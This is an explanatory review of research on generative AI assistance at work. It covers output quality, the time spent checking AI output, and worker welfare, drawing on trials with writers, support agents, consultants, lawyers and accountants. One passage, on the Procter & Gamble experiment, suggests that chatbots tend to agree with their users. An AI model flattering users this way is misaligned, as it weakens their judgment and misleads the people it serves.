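# AI assistance at work: its effect on output quality, the labour of checking it, and worker welfare

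## What does it mean to ask whether AI raises the quality of work?

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images and other material in response to a request in ordinary language. Its use at work spread quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people now use it to draft reports, answer customers, summarise records and write programs. Much of what it produces is good, but some contains mistakes that are hard to see, so somebody usually has to do the work of checking it.

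### Augmentation and automation

AI augments work when a person still does the work or answers for it, and automates work when it removes the person from the task. An accountant who has a chatbot draft a letter to a client, then reads and signs it, is using AI for augmentation. If the firm's system sends the letter without anyone at the firm reading it, the firm has automated that task.

Economists draw the line between automating work and assisting it in slightly different places. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) reserves the term "labor-augmenting" for tools that make workers more effective at tasks they already do, such as an electrician's electric cable stripper. Its example of automation is a robot that installs the cable. Autor's lecture slides, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), focus on what happens to expertise.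 Automation eliminates the expertise even if a worker stays, as in ride-hailing, while what he calls collaboration eliminates supporting tasks and leaves the expertise in place, as in accounting.

Most real uses fall in between. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, treat automation as a continuum and argue that firms will often stop partway along it, because the last few points of accuracy cost far more than the early ones and people can handle the remainder more cheaply. In the model of software production in Demirer, Musolff and Yang's *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), AI partially automates a stage of work when it generates the output but a person must review that output before it can be used. Usable output is then the smaller of what the AI generates and what reviewers have time to clear. If an hour of review clears four units and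 the team has two hours for review, it gets at most eight usable units, however many the AI generates. Full automation is the limiting case in which review takes no time. Partial automation in this sense still counts as augmentation under the broader definition above, since a person answers for the result.

A person can be responsible for work while doing very little of it, though. Autor describes a 2023 experiment in which Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave professionals access to ChatGPT for writing tasks. A third of those professionals reported submitting ChatGPT's first output unedited.

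### What counts as quality, and how to measure it

Output quality is how well finished work serves its purpose. Quantity is how much work gets finished, and speed is how long each piece takes. People often call all three "productivity", but one can improve while another gets worse. A support agent who used to close ten cases an hour and now closes twelve has improved in quantity and speed. If three of the twelve customers have to call back, the agent has solved only nine problems in that hour, down from ten.

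Expert grading is the most direct way to measure quality. In *GDPval*, a test that OpenAI built from real work in 44 occupations, professionals compared unlabelled work by people and by AI models (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Two graders agreed 71% of the time, so even careful grades depend a fair amount on taste, and graders may sometimes have recognised a model by its style. A ranking also doesn't show how bad the losing entry was. When other experts reviewed the work on which GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated it acceptable but weaker than the human version. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and roughly 3% were "catastrophic".

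Graders also respond to polish, and AI is good at producing it. Armstrong and Shah (2026) warn in *Humans in the Loop*, based on three years of interviews and workshops with more than fifty companies, that workers can use AI to produce work that looks valid and impressive but contains errors or hides a lack of understanding. The worst of this work, often called workslop, looks finished but leaves the recipient to supply the missing substance, and a grader in a hurry may well give it a good mark.

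Error rates suit work that has a right answer, such as a figure in a financial brief or a program that has to pass its tests. In *Counting the Bandages*, the independent researcher Lijo (2026) defines a defect as anything the task's owner would send back, and proposes that auditors look for defects in finished work done with and without AI, without knowing which is which. A simple count of defects gives a wrong colour on a slide the same weight as a wrong figure in a board paper. It also leaves out clarity, originality and other qualities that correct work can lack.

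Customer outcomes, such as resolved complaints or satisfaction scores, help show how the work affects the people it is for. But price and waiting time also affect satisfaction scores, and a customer can be happy with a wrong answer.

Counting later repairs reveals some of the errors that graders and customers miss. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, draws on records from the software vendor Faros AI, which tracks bugs per developer and incidents per pull request across 22,000 developers. A pull request is a proposed change to code, which other programmers normally review before they merge it. These counts omit errors that nobody discovers, and a team that starts looking harder for errors will record more repairs even if its work is no worse than before.

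Actual use is the last test, since work that nobody uses serves no purpose, however well made. Demirer and colleagues therefore examine the ratings and downloads of new apps as well as the amount of code. But use takes time to build, so a low count may mean that an app is poor or that people have not found it yet. Demirer and colleagues concede that they cannot separate the two with their data.

Whatever measure of quality a study uses, its result applies to the tasks it tested and may not hold for similar ones. The line between tasks that AI systems do well and tasks they do badly, called the capability frontier, is uneven. Tasks that look similar can fall on opposite sides of it, and a user often cannot tell from the task which side it is on.

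### Three generations of tools

The tools have changed as fast as the research on them. Programming shows this most clearly because programmers adopted each kind of tool early. Autocomplete tools suggest the next lines while the programmer types. GitHub's Copilot, launched in 2022, was the first to be widely used. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions and write drafts in a separate window, and the user transfers the results into their work. An agent carries out a task of many steps with little or no human input. *Agentic Much?* (2026) defines an agent more technically as a language model that runs in a loop, has access to tools, and aims to complete a given goal.

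Demirer and colleagues further divide agents into two kinds. The first, which spread from early 2025, makes changes while the programmer watches and approves them. The second, which came later, takes an assignment, works alone on a remote machine and submits a pull request. GitHub released an agent of the second kind in May 2025. Some products can work either way, so the boundary is loose.

A finding about one generation of AI models may not hold for the next because the error rate changes. Hobbyists and start-ups were already building agents in 2023, but the models weren't capable enough to make them work. According to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), the best model of that time solved 1.96% of the problems in SWE-bench, a standard set of real programming tasks. A study of agents from that year would be nearly useless as a guide to today's agents.

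Agents also change the person's job. Someone using autocomplete reads a line or two at a time and accepts or rejects it. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers supervising agents and identified seven stages of this work: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching the agent, fixing things by hand, and updating instructions for reuse. Researchers studying autocomplete would have had little reason to measure most of these stages.

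Three activities recur in every kind of AI-assisted work. Verification is checking an AI output for errors before anyone uses it. Monitoring is watching an AI system while it works, so that someone can step in when it goes wrong. Rework is correcting or redoing output that failed a check. The verification burden is the time and mental effort people spend on all three.

### What each kind of study can show

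In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign who may use the tool, or on which tasks. Merola, Ernst and colleagues (2026) explain in *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization*, their review for the International Labour Organization, that this lets researchers attribute a difference in results to the tool with high confidence. A trial measures an average effect, but it usually cannot show how often the tool helped, because each task is done only once, with AI or without. Lijo reanalysed 246 tasks from a 2025 trial with experienced programmers and found the data consistent with AI having helped on between 3% and 82% of them. Trials are also getting harder to run. METR (2026), the research organisation behind that trial, began another in August 2025 and found more developers unwilling to do half their work without AI, though a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour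 probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were holding back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. The trial was probably losing the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers also ran several agents at once or did unrelated work while they waited, which made the time per task hard to measure.

A difference-in-differences study compares the change among adopters of a tool with the change among non-adopters or later adopters, so it doesn't require random assignment. If adopters go from ten reports a month to fourteen while everyone else goes from ten to twelve, the estimated effect of the tool is two extra reports a month. This estimate is right only if both groups' output would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Nobody can observe that, and a programmer may well take up an agent because a busy project is starting, which would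 raise output anyway. Demirer and colleagues use a closely related method. They match each adopter with a similarly active programmer from the same week one year earlier, check that the two groups followed the same trend before adoption, and repeat the analysis on coding tools that contain no AI. These precautions make bias less likely but don't rule it out. The advantage of the method is that it lets them study more than 100,000 developers doing their own work.

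Self-report surveys ask people how much they use AI and what they think it does for them. A survey with a representative sample can show how common AI use is across a whole country, which no trial can. Merola and colleagues cite a survey of 5,512 Korean workers, in which 51.8% used generative AI for their job and reported saving 3.8% of their working time on average. Workers who reported larger savings were only slightly more likely to report producing more. Surveys are much less reliable for measuring the size of an effect, because respondents have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. Lijo notes that the programmers in METR's first trial misjudged their own speed-up by about 40 percentage points. But asking people is often the only way to measure strain or their sense of control over their day.

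### Counting the time

Net time saved is the time a task would take by hand, minus the time for prompting, checking and correcting. AI saves time only if

T_hand > T_prompt + T_check + q × T_correct

where q is the chance that the output needs correcting. Take a report that needs 60 minutes by hand. Prompting takes 5 minutes, checking takes 15, and three drafts in ten need 40 minutes of correction. The average is 5 + 15 + 0.3 × 40 = 32 minutes, a net saving of 28. Now give the AI a subject it handles badly, so that checking takes 30 minutes and eight drafts in ten need correction. The total is 5 + 30 + 0.8 × 40 = 67 minutes, and the worker would have done better to write the report alone. With a check that long, the tool breaks even when q is 0.625.

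Better AI lowers q, but that helps only up to a point. In the easier case, even a flawless model would leave 20 minutes of prompting and checking. As long as somebody still spends 15 of those minutes reading, the work can go at most three times as fast.

Patwardhan and colleagues made a similar calculation for GDPval. An expert needed 404 minutes per task on average and GPT-5 about four and a half, which makes the model 90 times as fast. But review took 109 minutes, estimated from the time graders took, and GPT-5's version beat the expert's only 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the remaining 61% of tasks from scratch, the whole process averages about 360 minutes per task, which is only 1.12 times as fast as the expert working alone. With the older GPT-4o, the expert would have been slower than without it. Redoing all those tasks is a harsh assumption, because many of the losing drafts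 were usable. Lijo assumes instead that repairs take no time, and gets a speedup of 3.6 times. These figures are from 2025 and newer models should do better, but if every task still needs 109 minutes of review, even an instant and perfect model could not make the work more than about 3.7 times as fast.

All of this supposes that the check finds every error. Let it find only a share d. The worker then corrects only the errors that turned up, so the last term becomes q × d × T_correct, and a share q × (1 − d) of the outputs still goes out wrong. For the 60-minute report with q = 0.3:

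| How the worker checks | Minutes per report | Reports that go out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes, finds every error | 32 | 0 in 100 |
| 15 minutes, finds half | 26 | 15 in 100 |
| Not at all | 5 | 30 in 100 |

In a study that recorded only time, workers who never checked the AI's output would look the most productive. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny, would then look like a productivity gain. Studies therefore have to measure quality as well as time, and compare the error rate with that of unaided work, since people also make mistakes without AI.

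Lijo combines the two by asking how much time fixing an error would have to take to cancel the saving. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only when a defect takes less than 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes to fix. How much checking is worth doing also depends on this repair time, and the person who spends it is often a colleague or a customer whose hours no one has counted.

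### Worker welfare

Worker welfare is how well off a worker is, counting pay, hours, strain, autonomy, skills and job security. Saving time does not necessarily improve any of these. The worker in the example might use the 28 minutes to rest or finish earlier, or might have to write another report. If a whole department saves time, the employer might employ fewer people. In the surveys that Merola and colleagues review, workers seem to have spent the saved time mostly on leisure at work and on other tasks, with no visible rise in pay.

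Pay can fall when workers become more productive. Acemoglu and colleagues call the effect of labour-augmenting tools on earnings ambiguous, because higher output tends to push down the price of what workers make. An electrician who installs twice as much cable at 40% of the old price per metre earns a fifth less. The effect on pay depends largely on whether the electrician's expertise stays scarce.

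Skills belong on the list for their own sake and because they affect the quality of later work. Armstrong and Shah argue that users need to know their field well enough to check what AI gives them. They also point to early evidence that people who hand a task to AI may not retain the knowledge they would have gained by doing it themselves. Such a worker could save time for years while getting worse at judging the AI's drafts.

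## When does AI help raise quality?

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports one of the earliest clear results, from short writing tasks. In January and February 2023, Noy and Zhang asked 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers, to complete two assignments of 20 to 30 minutes each, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Participants earned a bonus for good work. Between the two tasks, half of them got access to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the results from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI.

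On the second task, the group with ChatGPT took 40% less time, about 16 minutes instead of 27, and the quality of their work rose by 18%. Their grades rose by 0.45 standard deviations, the unit most of these studies use, which is enough to lift an average piece of work above roughly two-thirds of the pieces written without AI. The effect of using the tool is probably larger than these figures, because a fifth of the people with access never used it and some people without access did.

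People with ChatGPT also enjoyed the task more, by 0.5 standard deviations. They became more worried and more excited about how AI would affect their occupations, but these changes had disappeared two weeks later.

The tasks suited the tool well because they called for clear, persuasive and fairly generic writing, and a short prompt could contain all the information the chatbot needed. They didn't require knowledge of a particular company, and nobody checked the facts. When Noy and Zhang later asked participants about their real jobs, about a third of those who weren't using ChatGPT at work said it wasn't useful to them, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products.

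### Customer service

Customer support is a harder test because the customer's problem is either solved or not. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 support agents at a large American business software company in *Generative AI at Work* (2023). Most worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small-business owners in chats that lasted about 40 minutes. In late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave many of them an assistant built on GPT-3, an older model than the one behind the first ChatGPT. The assistant suggested replies and links to technical documents, and the agents decided whether to use them. Agents received the assistant at different times, so the researchers could use a difference-in-differences comparison.

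Agents with the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour. Almost all of this gain came from handling more chats, about 15% more per hour, partly because agents could more easily handle several at once. The share of chats that ended in a solution barely changed from 82%, and customer satisfaction stayed the same.

Novices improved more than these averages show, solving a larger share of their customers' problems and earning better satisfaction scores. With the assistant, agents with two months' experience performed as well as unassisted agents with more than six. Quality fell slightly on both measures among the most skilled agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant's recommendations distracted these agents, or tempted them to send an adequate reply instead of working out a better one.

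Occasional software outages made it possible to test whether agents had learned from the assistant. During outages, agents who had used it for three months still finished their chats faster than they had before they got it, while those who had used it for only one month were hardly any faster. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy. They also cover only how long the chats took, so they don't show whether the quality of the agents' unassisted work improved.

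The job may have become more pleasant. Customers wrote in a friendlier tone and were about a quarter less likely to ask to speak to a manager. New agents were less likely to quit, although the company may have given the assistant to people it expected to stay.

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, tested a similar assistant at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, this time with random assignment. For four weeks in January and February 2024, 2,895 agents had a tool that proposed a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, while 3,045 agents worked without it. All the agents had been in the job for less than a year. They handled refunds, exchanges, repairs and similar requests in chats of about eight minutes, which was quicker and more standardised work than software support.

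Access to the assistant cut the time agents needed to identify the problem by 7.9% and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%. Customer ratings rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. These effects are small partly because agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using the suggestions had about four times as large an effect as having access to them.

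But customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days, which happened after 38% of chats. Company rules probably explain this. The assistant helped agents understand and respond to complaints but gave them no new authority to settle them.

### Product development

Few office tasks have an outcome as clear as a solved complaint. The value of a new product idea, for example, may take years to show, so *The Cybernetic Teammate* relies on expert grades. In its mid-2024 experiment, 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day on real problems from their own business units. Some worked alone, and others worked in pairs, with one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. About half of the individuals and half of the pairs had a tool based on GPT-4 and an hour of training in using it.

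Individuals with AI produced proposals that scored 0.37 standard deviations, or about 10%, higher than those of individuals without it. Pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than individuals without AI, so one person with the tool did about as well as two people without it. Pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher, which was not a statistically significant improvement on pairs without AI. But pairs with AI were the most likely to produce exceptional proposals. About 15% of their proposals ranked in the top tenth of all submissions, compared with 6% for individuals without AI.

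The experiment also measured coming up with ideas separately from choosing among them. Everyone came up with five ideas and then picked one to develop. AI made the five ideas better on average, but people who used it were worse at picking the best one. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, compared with roughly 37% with AI and 20% for a random pick. The chosen ideas were still better with AI because the whole list was stronger.

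The weaker choices may have several causes. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, whereas a colleague may object. People may also understand an idea less well if they didn't think of it themselves. Some participants may never have asked the tool to help them choose, so the result is about human judgment after working with AI and is weak evidence of how well the AI would have chosen.

Participants reported their feelings before and after the task. Enthusiasm, energy and excitement rose by 0.46 standard deviations more among individuals with AI than among those without it, a larger boost than people got from working with a colleague. Anxiety and frustration fell. But people with AI were less confident in their work, and 9 percentage points less likely to expect to place in the top tenth. These results come from a single day, with employees who had signed up to learn about AI, so they are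 weak evidence of how those employees would feel after a year of using it.

### Law and accounting

In law and accounting, a plausible mistake can do serious damage. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, reports the first randomised trial of AI assistance in legal analysis. Law students worked much faster with GPT-4, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

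Newer tools did better. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before it answers, and Vincent AI, a legal product that bases its answers on legal sources it looks up. According to Michigan Law (2025), 127 students from two universities each completed six tasks, such as drafting a contract or analysing a complaint. They did two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent. Both tools significantly raised the quality of the work, and AI raised productivity by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks.

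The students' analysis went deeper with o1-preview, but Vincent had the advantage of not increasing the number of hallucinations, which are cases, quotations or facts that a model has made up. In law, this matters as much as the average grade because a single invented case can discredit an otherwise excellent filing.

Four University of Minnesota professors published another trial in April 2026. It involved about 100 law students and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Midwest Frontier AI reports. One group used AI to pull together a set of legal materials, which improved that work by 50% to 70%, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*. Everyone then wrote a legal analysis without AI, and the students who had used it earlier still did better. Finally, all the students used AI to revise their analyses, which tended to improve weak drafts and worsen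 the best ones, TaxProf Blog notes.

Even this trial used a model from 2025, and workers now have considerably stronger ones.

Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie studied AI use in accounting by surveying 277 accountants and analysing hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized firms. Accountants who used AI kept ledgers that were 12% more detailed and closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a blog post on the same study, reports that they also served 55% more clients per week. The heaviest users spent about 3.5 fewer hours a week on data entry, and AI users spent more time talking to clients and checking quality.

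A detailed ledger is more useful than a vague one, but it isn't necessarily more accurate, because an expense can be assigned to a very specific category that is wrong. The accountants who chose to use AI may also have already been better organised. A small randomised pilot by the same researchers provides better evidence on accuracy. In it, people with AI categorised items faster and made fewer mistakes.

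### How AI improves the work

AI can raise quality by spreading good practice. Developers trained the support company's assistant on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. After it was introduced, less skilled agents changed their writing more than top agents did. The similarity between the two groups' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that changes in what customers asked about could explain some of this. At Procter & Gamble, researchers working alone tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff marketing ones, but this difference disappeared when they used AI.

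AI assistance helps most with problems that are unfamiliar to the worker but common in the AI's training data. In the support study, the assistant shortened chats about the most common problems by around 10%, since even new agents know how to handle requests such as password resets. It shortened chats about moderately rare problems by 14%, and chats about the rarest by 11%, probably because the assistant also had few examples of those to learn from.

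A second way AI can raise quality is by providing a better first draft, which seems to explain nearly all of the improvement in Noy and Zhang's experiment. Participants who edited ChatGPT's text typically spent only a few minutes on it, and those who spent longer did not get better grades. Graders also rated samples of raw ChatGPT output as highly as the work that participants submitted with its help.

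AI could also improve work by freeing time for revision, though the evidence for this is weaker. Noy and Zhang required a fifth of their participants to spend exactly 15 minutes on each task. In this group, those with ChatGPT had time to spare, but their grades were only 0.33 standard deviations higher than those of participants without it, no more than the gain among people who could stop when they liked. The group was small, and its result was not statistically significant.

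The time AI saves seems to help more when people use it to understand the subject. One of the researchers behind the Minnesota trial says in a comment on Leiter Reports (2026) that AI helped students understand the legal sources, which improved their own reasoning later. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates who had AI spent less time writing and more time looking for information, and their test scores on a new topic were 0.25 standard deviations higher.

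### Do weaker workers gain the most?

AI often, but not always, narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers. Many early studies found this, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that experiments with management consultants and programmers did too.

| Study | Basis for comparing workers | Lower group | Upper group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | Grade on a first task without AI | Grade up 1 to 2 points out of 7 | Same grade, about 10 minutes saved |
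| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Past speed, solutions and satisfaction | 36% more problems solved per hour | No significant change per hour, slightly lower quality |
| Ni and colleagues | Past customer ratings | Rating up 0.81 points out of 5 | Rating down 0.28 points, slightly more repeat contacts |
| *The Cybernetic Teammate* | Whether product development is a regular part of the job | Quality up 0.32 standard deviations | Quality up 0.43 standard deviations |

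Part of the narrowing could be regression to the mean. An agent who got terrible ratings last month was probably a bit unlucky with customers as well as a bit bad at the job, and would do better this month with or without AI. The best agents would tend to slip back for the same reason.

Noy and Zhang's result holds up against this objection. Among people without ChatGPT, those who did well on the first task tended to do well on the second, with a correlation of 0.41. With ChatGPT the correlation was only 0.14, so the tool clearly had an effect beyond chance. In the support study, quality also fell slightly among agents with more than a year in the job. Luck can't easily explain that, because the researchers grouped agents by length of service, not past scores.

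The Alibaba figures are harder to interpret. Ni and colleagues had a control group, which ought to remove the problem. Yet the average rating of the weakest agents with the tool rose by 0.80, from 2.18 to 2.98, and the estimated effect of the tool is 0.81. Taken at face value, this means that the ratings of equally low-rated agents without the tool did not improve at all, which would be surprising when customers rate only about 15% of chats. The real gain may be much smaller. The same doubt applies to the fall in the top agents' ratings.

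Other evidence, however, suggests that the best Alibaba agents got worse. When they used the assistant, they spent more time away in other chats and took 9% longer to reply, and more customers came back within ten minutes. Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupted a routine that had worked well. They found no sign that the best agents trusted it too much, since those agents used it less than half as often as the weakest did. In the Minnesota law trial, by contrast, everyone used AI for the final revision, so there was no comparison group to show how much of the decline among the best drafts was due to AI rather than chance.

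Among accountants, AI widened the gap between senior and junior staff. The software in Choi and Xie's study attached a confidence score to each suggestion. Murray (2025) reports in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* that senior accountants tended to step in when the score was low, while junior staff were more likely to accept the suggestion anyway. The seniors gained more as a result. They also used AI more for simple jobs, such as sorting transactions, and less for difficult ones. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the students in the middle gained most.

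A reasonable guess is that weaker workers gain most when the AI's suggestion is usually better than what they would have done, because they only have to accept it. When the suggestions are unreliable, workers have to know which ones to reject, and experience helps with that. The same tool could therefore narrow the gap between weaker and stronger workers on one task and widen it on another. Better models should give reliable suggestions on more tasks, though they may also leave experts with less to add.

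Similar output can also hide differences in skill. Two people who submit nearly the same ChatGPT text will get nearly the same grade, whatever each could have written alone. Tools that learn from the best workers also have a longer-term problem. The top support agents followed more of the assistant's suggestions over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. If they stop coming up with their own solutions, later versions of the assistant will have fewer good examples to learn from.

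### Polish and substance

Graders respond to polish, so some of these higher grades may reflect style alone. Noy and Zhang's graders marked writing, content and originality separately, and all three marks rose by similar amounts. This is only weak evidence that the ideas improved too, because good writing can make ideas look better than they are.

The Procter & Gamble experiment tested more directly whether graders simply preferred longer proposals. Individuals with AI wrote nearly 900 words on average, compared with about 380 without it, but among people without AI, longer proposals didn't score higher. Adjusting for typing errors hardly changed the results. The advantage of using AI was already visible in the five initial ideas, before anyone had developed one into a full proposal.

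These checks make it unlikely that polish explains the whole gain, but they don't rule out a partial effect. People without AI probably wrote few proposals as long as the typical AI one, so their scores can't show how graders treat texts of that length. AI also helped word the initial ideas. A cleaner test would rewrite every proposal in the same style before grading.

In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students with AI wrote longer essays with shorter sentences and simpler words, and independent graders preferred these essays. The students had also learned more, so their higher grades reflect some mixture of knowledge and readability. Readability is part of quality in most jobs. For example, a client benefits from being able to understand a letter, provided that what it says is true.

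Alibaba's data show the difference between customer satisfaction and problem resolution most clearly, because they cover both. Customers gave higher ratings with the assistant, but their problems came back just as often. They did benefit from faster service, but a manager who judged the assistant by ratings alone would have overestimated how much it helped.

Tasks with right answers avoid most of this difficulty. In *Measuring the Impact of AI on Information Worker Productivity*, Edelman, Ngwe and Peng gave 310 people office tasks that included finding information in files and emails and answering multiple-choice questions about it. People with an AI tool were faster, even after the researchers took accuracy and quality into account. This shows a gain in speed without a hidden loss of accuracy, which is a more modest result than an improvement in quality.

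## When does AI help lower quality?

On some tasks with a right answer, AI help has made people less accurate. The best-known case is a 2023 experiment at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) studied 758 BCG consultants working on realistic assignments with or without the April 2023 version of GPT-4, then the most capable model available. The researchers released their first results that September, and *Organization Science* published the study in March 2026 (HBS AI Institute, 2026).

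### The consultants' experiment

All the consultants began with a practice task without AI. The researchers then randomly divided them into three groups. One continued without AI, another got GPT-4, and the third got GPT-4 plus videos and documents on writing good prompts.

About half of the consultants, 385 people, developed a new shoe for a neglected market through 18 small tasks, such as proposing ideas, segmenting the market and drafting a press release. The other 373 advised the head of a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. Senior BCG staff designed both assignments to resemble the consultants' normal work, and the researchers tested them beforehand to make sure GPT-4 did well on the first and badly on the second.

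The brand assignment came with a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but people needed subtle details from the notes to interpret the figures correctly. GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion when given the instructions, figures and notes together, so a consultant who pasted everything into it would get a wrong answer supported by a good argument.

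| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: average grade out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe: minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand: correct recommendations | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand: grade for the argument, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe assignment, AI raised grades by 30% to 34%, and consultants who used it finished more of the tasks. Shoe design experts who regraded the answers, without knowing who had used AI, found an even larger improvement. Consultants who had scored in the lower half on the practice task gained the most, but the upper half gained too.

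On the brand assignment, AI made people faster but more often wrong. Dividing the time spent by the share of correct answers gives about 44 minutes per correct recommendation in all three groups, so a manager who counted only correct recommendations per hour would have seen no difference. But the higher error rate matters a great deal, because a client usually asks for one recommendation and acts on it.

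Training seems to have made the problem worse, although the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance. Perhaps people who had just learned to use the tool better were more willing to believe its output.

BCG consultants and business students graded the arguments without knowing which brand was correct. They preferred the recommendations written with AI, including the wrong ones. Wrong recommendations written with AI scored roughly 7 out of 10, while correct ones written without it averaged 6. An executive who read both without checking the data would probably have found the wrong one more convincing.

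The experiment can't show how often AI misleads people like this in ordinary work, since it included only one task of this kind, which the researchers picked because GPT-4 failed at it. BCG also rewarded participants for quality rather than speed, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues caution that the effects could be quite different where employers reward speed.

Current models are far stronger than GPT-4 was in 2023 and would very likely solve the brand case, which mostly requires reading a few documents carefully. So the 19-point average drop in correct answers is out of date as an estimate of how AI affects consultants' work. The behaviour behind the drop may last longer. The consultants were highly selected and doing a familiar kind of work, yet many followed the tool to the wrong answer even though nobody made them rely on it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues blame the unevenness of AI's abilities,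 which they call a "jagged" frontier. People who see the tool do one task very well have little reason to expect it to fail at the next.

### Choosing what to do with advice

For some work, quality depends more on what the user does with the AI's output than on the output itself. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that randomly gave some small business owners in Kenya access to a business assistant based on GPT-4. According to an early version of the paper, the experiment lasted five months and involved 640 entrepreneurs.

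The study did not detect an average effect on revenue and profit. But businesses that were already doing well performed just over 15% better with the assistant, while those doing badly performed about 8% worse. If the two groups were the same size, the average gain would be about 3.5%, which is hard to distinguish from zero because small businesses' income varies so much. The exact figures deserve some caution, since results for subgroups are generally less reliable than results for a whole sample.

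Otis and colleagues found that better and weaker entrepreneurs asked similar questions and received similar advice, but differed in which suggestions they picked and how they carried them out. People with AI at Procter & Gamble also chose less well, but their ideas had improved enough overall to make up for it. A shop owner who picks an unsuitable suggestion may spend money on it and end up worse off than with no advice.

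All these comparisons are between people with AI and people without it. A stricter standard is whether the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Suppose an insurance assessor makes the right decision 80% of the time, an AI 90% of the time, and the assessor using the AI 85% of the time. A trial of the tool would show a five-point improvement, even though the AI would have done better without the assessor.

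Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone addressed this question in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis that pooled the results of many earlier experiments. Dell'Acqua and colleagues summarise this and related research as showing that AI brings larger gains in generating ideas and creating content than in making judgments and decisions. The BCG results fit this pattern. On the brand assignment, consultants with GPT-4 did better than GPT-4 would have done alone, but worse than consultants without it.

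A likely reason is that parts of a text are easier to combine than conflicting decisions. A writer can keep the AI's structure and replace its examples, but an assessor who disagrees with the AI about a claim has to choose one answer, and having both helps only if she can tell which is more likely to be right.

Both the meta-analysis and the Kenyan experiment predate today's models. AI is now better than people at many more tasks, so following it does less harm than it used to, and overruling it does more. The insurance assessor, for example, would do best to accept nearly everything from an AI that was right 99% of the time, unless she could spot the 1% it got wrong. Stronger models should also give the Kenyan entrepreneurs fewer bad suggestions. They probably help less with carrying out a suggestion, or with judging whether it suits a shop that the owner hasn't described well.

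### Trials of office assistants

The British government has tested AI on more ordinary work. From October 2024 to March 2025, 3,549 staff at the Department for Work and Pensions used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. The department's report, *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), relies largely on surveys of users and a comparison group. Markson's *Copilot trial* (2026) reports that staff saved 19 minutes a day on average and that 73% said their work was better. But people can't report errors they haven't noticed, and the BCG consultants who recommended the wrong brand might well have said that AI had improved their work.

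The Department for Business and Trade ran a smaller pilot of the same assistant, with 1,000 licences, from October to December 2024. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), draws on usable diaries from 300 users, who recorded about 1,400 tasks and estimated how long each would have taken without Copilot. If someone didn't use the output, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the evaluators counted the time spent as a loss. This rule is sensible because quickly making a picture that nobody needed doesn't save time.

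Copilot saved a little time on most kinds of task, with the largest savings in written work. Scheduling meetings and generating images took longer with it. Users were satisfied with Copilot in 80% of tasks overall, but in only 54% of those involving slides.

The evaluators also watched six people with Copilot and five without it do short exercises, including summarising information, drafting a report, analysing data and making slides. Another analyst, who didn't know which people had used Copilot, then marked the results for accuracy and for quality, which covered format, tone and presentation.

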